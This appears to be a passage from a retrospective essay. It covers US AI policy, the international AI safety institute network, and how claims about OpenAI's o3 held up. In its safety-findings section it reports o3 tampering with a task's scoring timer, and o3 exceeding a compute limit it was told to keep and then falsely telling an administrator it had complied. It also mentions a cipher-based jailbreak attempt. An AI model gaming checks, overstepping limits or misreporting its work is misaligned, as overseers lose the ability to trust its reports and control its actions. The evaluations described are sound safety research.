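Congress has not created the programme, but in the defence authorisation act for 2026 it told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI. Other recommendations from the Commission's 2024 list made more progress. One was to end the duty-free exemption for parcels worth under $800. In 2025 Trump suspended the exemption and Congress voted to repeal it.

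The closest thing to an AI Manhattan Project was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. He compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order required the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' supercomputers with the government's huge scientific datasets. Researchers would use the combined system to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments, in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and new materials. The department had 270 days to demonstrate the system on at least one problem.

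Trump borrowed the Commission's Manhattan Project comparison for the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up science. His order did not make AGI the goal or give AI suppliers a DX rating. Some of the research has military uses, but the mission gives China much less reason for alarm than a declared race for military supremacy would.

Of the ten most important recommendations in the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), nine are public, and none of those calls for an AGI programme. The other, on competition with China in advanced technology, is classified, so it may include the idea. On AI, the Commission wanted tracking technology in the most advanced chips. It also wanted America to stop selling some powerful chips abroad and instead rent out access to them over the internet, so that the government could cut off customers who misused them.

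The Commission's new race was in quantum computing, with a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. This time it said openly that it "presumes" China is racing to build a quantum computer able to break codes and is probably hiding its best work. Kuiken's argument about AGI was similar, and the Commission would have been more honest if it had made its case that way in the 2024 report.

In March 2026 the USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) repeated the Commission's definition of AGI in a glossary, but the paper was about Chinese open-weight models. It argued that these models need less computing power to use, so Chinese factories can adopt them widely and collect valuable industrial data without the best chips. On this view, China could gain a lasting advantage without building AGI first, and a crash programme to build it would be a poor response.

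Kuiken had become vice-chair by the time the USCC published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November. The report's AI chapter covers China's efforts to control every layer of the technology, from chips to finished models. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the Commission wants independent security reviews and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure. Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales did not use up manufacturing capacity America needed.

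Some members of Congress have the same worry. In a joint report that month, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already widely use Chinese open-weight models, and that the United States has no open-weight competitor at a similar price and quality. Its first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". In issue 44, the newsletter had urged developers to withhold the weights of models with military uses. Two years later, the committee was at least as worried about Americans leaving the open-weight market to China.

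### The San Francisco meeting

The international network had a more modest purpose than the Commission's programme. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which chaired it first. China was not a member. In their *Mission statement* (2024), the members described their institutes as technical organisations and said they were building on an agreement they reached in Seoul in May. They planned to do research together, agree on good ways to test models, interpret results in a similar way, and share information with countries that had less expertise.

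Members agreed at the meeting that assessments of AI risk should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many interested groups, regularly updated and reproducible, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024). These principles are sensible, but they do not set a limit on acceptable risk. The American government also announced a taskforce, TRAINS, through which the US institute would work with the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other departments to test models for national security risks.

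Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research, all of it on AI-generated content such as fraudulent impersonations and sexual images made without consent, and none on weapons or loss of control. The largest contribution for the first year, $3.8 million, was to come from the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration closed in 2025.

The most useful product was probably the first joint test. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave the same exams to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and compared the results. They chose old, easy exams on purpose, because they wanted to learn about testing and not about Llama. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores:

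| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |

On the mathematics questions, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each question, but their first results differed by more than five percentage points. They shared their code and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text they let the model write. Once they resolved these differences, the gap almost disappeared.

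The reading test included questions that the passage did not answer, to see whether the model would make up answers. F1 measures how closely the model's answer matches the correct one. Here the differences came from deliberate choices about how to prompt the model. The Americans gave detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step. The British used the same model with basic instructions and no examples, and scored more than nine points lower.

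The American institute also tested Llama in fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The institute had written its worked examples in English, so the test itself may have caused some of the gap.

These results matter for any law that depends on a test score. If a government restricted models that scored above 80 on some dangerous skill, two competent laboratories could disagree about whether the same model was legal. The institutes suggested agreeing on test methods in advance and reporting a range of scores instead of a single number.

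### New names and new remits

Britain was the first to drop the word "safety", renaming its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The newsletter listed the change in issue 49. Ministers told the institute to concentrate on serious threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The change was smaller than it sounded, since the institute had always tested models for dangerous abilities and still does. It also still studies how people might lose control of AI, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

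The American change in June 2025 was more openly political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. But he kept the institute's main job of making voluntary agreements with AI companies and testing whether their models can help with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons, much as Biden's National Security Memorandum had asked.

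Lutnick also gave it work that fitted the administration's rivalry with China. It looks for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in other countries' AI, and opposes foreign rules it considers a burden on American companies. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models were less capable than leading American ones and much more easily made to perform harmful tasks. Trump's June 2026 order gave some of the testing to the National Security Agency.

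The network continued, with less American involvement at first. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes its next joint exercise, which coincided with the Paris summit in February 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists nine of the ten founding members as participants, all except the United States, which had become chair less than three months earlier.

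A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, for risks such as fraud and leaks of private information. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes the joint tests better than the old one, because from the first exercise the members had worked mainly on how to measure AI models and had left each government to decide what to do about the results.

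## What was o3, and how have the claims made for it held up?

o3 works in much the same way as o1, which the newsletter had explained in issue 42.

### o1 and the price of thinking longer

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. As the Center for AI Safety described in issue 42, OpenAI also trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Through this training, o1 learned to write a long chain of reasoning, hidden from the user, before answering. It could break a hard problem into steps, detect its mistakes and try another approach.

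The issue reported that o1 reached the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions, while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, reached the 11th. It didn't mention that customers could not yet use the version with that score. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) puts o1-preview, the version on sale that autumn, at the 62nd percentile.

The writers were most interested in how o1 improved. According to OpenAI, o1's results improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, both on logarithmic scales. This means each equal gain requires multiplying the computing power by the same factor. If ten times the computing power adds ten points, the next ten points take a hundred times the original amount.

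The AI Safety Newsletter described this as a possible way around the limits on pretraining. If the trend continued, a developer that could no longer improve its models enough by pretraining bigger ones could instead spend the computing power on each answer. The drawback is that the developer has to pay for thinking time with every question, whereas pretraining is paid for once.

OpenAI rated the first o1 models a "medium" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, up from "low" for GPT-4o. The writers took this to mean that models could now give experts meaningful help with such weapons, and they thought a "high" rating might not be far off.

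### The December announcement

OpenAI presented o3 in a half-hour broadcast on 20 December 2024. Willison's *Live blog* (2024) recorded most of the results as they appeared, and Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* listed the others.

| Test | What the model has to do | Earlier result | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Work out the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples | 32% (o1) | 75.7% or 87.5% |
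| FrontierMath | Solve unpublished problems that typically take a specialist hours | About 2% (best model) | 25.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in existing software | 48.9% (o1) | 71.7% |
| Codeforces | Solve programming-contest problems, for a chess-style rating | 1891 (o1) | 2727 |

To rate its models on Codeforces, OpenAI simulated contests held after their training data ended, with the usual time limits. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports a rating of 2724 for an early version of o3, better than 99.8% of competitors. It lists o1 at 1673 rather than the 1891 OpenAI gave elsewhere, so o3's gain over o1 was between about 840 and 1,050 points, depending on which of OpenAI's figures one uses.

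The same paper gives an example of what the extra training did. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, OpenAI built a special version of o1. It wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem and grouped those that gave the same outputs. A selection method designed by OpenAI's researchers then chose up to 50 to submit. The system scored 213 out of 600 points.

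OpenAI later tried o3 on the same problems with a much simpler method. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing power. These scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of roughly 360. During training, o3 had learned to write a slow, simple program and use it to check the answers of its faster one, which replaced some of the checking that researchers had previously designed by hand.

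### What the ARC-AGI score cost

ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI, tested o3 itself on 100 puzzles that it does not publish. OpenAI asked it to use two settings, which differed in how many times o3 attempted each puzzle. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results:

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
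| Lower compute | 6 | 75.7% | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| Higher compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

The higher setting used about 172 times as much computing power and added 11.8 percentage points to the score. The cost for all 100 puzzles rose from $2,680 to $456,000, or about $38,000 for each extra puzzle solved. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

The dollar figures are estimates, because o3 had no price in December 2024. ARC Prize has revised them twice and now bases them on the price of o3-pro, a later product, at $80 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The ratio between the two settings' costs is more reliable.

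In the foundation's analysis, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet called the result a "genuine breakthrough", because GPT-4o had scored only 5% and no amount of extra computing power would have brought GPT-4 close to o3. This was good evidence for issue 42's idea that reasoning could get past the limits of pretraining. But Chollet did not think o3 was AGI, since it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. He expected it to score below 30% on the next version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computing power.

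OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles. That is a legitimate use of a training set, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it had helped.

### Teaching the model its rules

On the same day OpenAI published a safety method for its reasoning models. Earlier methods used written safety rules only to label or grade example answers, and the model had to infer the rules from the examples. In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the model learns the text of the rules and reasons about them before it answers. The training has three stages:

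1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. It gives the model the relevant rules along with a prompt, and the model writes an answer whose reasoning refers to them. A second model that knows the rules filters out poor answers. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on what is left, so that it has to recall them from memory.
3. The second model scores further answers, and reinforcement learning uses the scores to improve the reasoning.

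In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple cipher to ask how a pornography site can take payments that the police can't trace. o1 decodes the request in its hidden reasoning, recognises the cipher as an attempt to get round the rules, and refuses.

The published results came from OpenAI's own tests of o1, not o3. On a benchmark of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), o1 scored about 0.9 and GPT-4o about 0.4, according to the chart Willison captured. o1 also refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o, though o1-preview refused even fewer.

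OpenAI also invited outside researchers to test its next models before release. In *Early access for safety testing*, it asked them to design new tests or build controlled demonstrations of serious harm, and to apply by 10 January 2025. The company said this would not replace its formal testing. VentureBeat reported that applicants could choose o3 or the smaller o3-mini, but that o3 would not be ready for them for several weeks.

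### Who owned the mathematics problems?

The FrontierMath score was the first to be questioned. Epoch AI, a research institute, had built the test from new problems so that models could not have been trained on them. In January 2025 a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been told who was paying. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email each other about the problems.

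Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed the main points. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had the solutions except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the answers.

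According to The Decoder, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and there is no public evidence that it trained on them. But a company can gain from knowing a test without training on it, for example by choosing settings that suit the questions. OpenAI also ran the test itself, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* states that Epoch AI had no part in those runs. The most impressive score in mathematics was therefore the least independent of the four scores, since ARC Prize had run its own test.

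The public version of o3 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. TechCrunch, in an article reprinted by BusinessGhana, pointed out that OpenAI's December chart had included a lower score that matched Epoch's result. Mark Chen of OpenAI had also said in the broadcast that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". So OpenAI had disclosed the main qualification, but anyone who saw only the 25% figure would have expected a much better model. Epoch thought OpenAI's score might also have been higher because it used better supporting software or a different selection of problems.

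In June 2026 Epoch released a new version of the test after finding errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Some correct answers may therefore have counted as wrong in 2024, so neither 25% nor 10% precisely measures what o3 could do.

### The o3 that customers got

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January and the full o3 "shortly after that". o3-mini came out on 31 January 2025, but OpenAI did not release o3 as a separate product until 16 April.

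The public o3 was a different model from the one in the broadcast. OpenAI confirmed this to ARC Prize, whose *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences. The public model could use less computing power per question, accepted images as well as text, and had extra training for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score. Both scores are far below 75.7% but clearly better than o1's 32%. Nobody can say how much of the drop from 75.7% came from less computing power and how much from less practice on the puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored under 3%. Chollet was right that the new test would be hard for it, although his estimate was for the more powerful December version.

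The general claim about scaling has held up best. OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) reported that increasing both training compute and thinking time about tenfold still produced clear gains. The benefit in ordinary work was less dramatic than in the December tests. Outside experts found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks.

### What the safety tests found

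OpenAI released o3 with the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a report on the models' abilities and safety tests. The company concluded that o3 was below its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It had revised its risk framework since o1, and persuasion was no longer one of the categories.

o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and OpenAI thought its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, which would mean a High rating for biology. Issue 42's warning that a higher rating might be near was therefore reasonable.

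o3 was further from the threshold in hacking. Pattern Labs, a security company, gave it 36 challenges. It solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that it would be of limited use to a moderately skilled attacker. The American and British AI safety institutes also tested early versions.

The more troubling findings were about honesty. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI can work on its own, found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts. In one task, which was to make a calculation run faster on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, in some cases by changing the timer.

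Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, gave o3 and the smaller o4-mini a job that needed more than their limit of 100 computing credits, and told them not to change the limit. In one run the model raised it to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit. Apollo thought such behaviour was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, and both models schemed less than o1 in its tests. But these cases show a weakness in deliberative alignment as OpenAI had presented it, because the published results were mostly about which requests a model refuses, and a model that is good at refusing can still mislead people about its own work.

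o3 also made up more facts about people than o1 did. On questions about public figures, its hallucination rate was 33%, compared with 16% for o1. It gave more correct answers too, because it made more claims overall.

### When the newsletter caught up

Issue 46, in January 2025, did not mention o3. Issue 47, in February, covered the new models in a story that began with DeepSeek's R1. It reported that o3-mini was OpenAI's first model to reach "Medium" risk for autonomy, then covered Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. Deep Research ran on the full o3, so it was the public's first access to the model, ten weeks before the April release. Only subscribers paying $200 a month could use it.

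OpenAI had released Deep Research without a system card. The writers argued that this appeared to break its voluntary commitment to publish safety reports for all significant new public releases. Their argument was strong, because the release was public despite its high price, and users had access to the model before they could read its safety results. In issue 49, the Center for AI Safety noted in its links that OpenAI had since published a card, but did not return to whether OpenAI had broken its commitment.

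In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) measured the new models with Humanity's Last Exam, a test it had made with Scale AI. The exam had more than 3,000 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. The makers accepted a question only if current models got it wrong, so the first scores were bound to be low. When CAIS introduced the exam in issue 46, R1 led with 9.4%. Within weeks, o3-mini had scored 13% and Deep Research 26.5%.

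Part of that last jump came from tools, since Deep Research could browse the web and run code, so it is best compared with another model that has tools. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, nearly three times Deep Research's score 21 months earlier.

Issue 46 had reported the exam makers' view that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. Deep Research scored about half that in February 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 was well past 50% in November 2026, but neither score shows whether a model reached 50% by the end of 2025. The makers also warned that a high score would be evidence of expert knowledge, not of an ability to act independently. A reader commenting on issue 42 had made a similar objection, suggesting that teaching a course or building software over a long period would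 be a better test of AGI.

### The same tests in late 2026

ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in August, the same score o3 had reached at a cost of $4,560 a puzzle.

The foundation's third test, ARC-AGI-3, uses games with no instructions, so a model has to discover the goal by playing. Every leading model scored below 1% when the test launched, according to R&D World, and GPT-6.2 now scores 100%. Scores still depend heavily on how the tester runs the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, but 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. The foundation still does not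 call this AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and goals.

FrontierMath scores from before June 2026 are not directly comparable with scores on the corrected version. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a different kind of test, made up of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. Models have to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. No company could have had the answers when the test began, because nobody had solved the problems.
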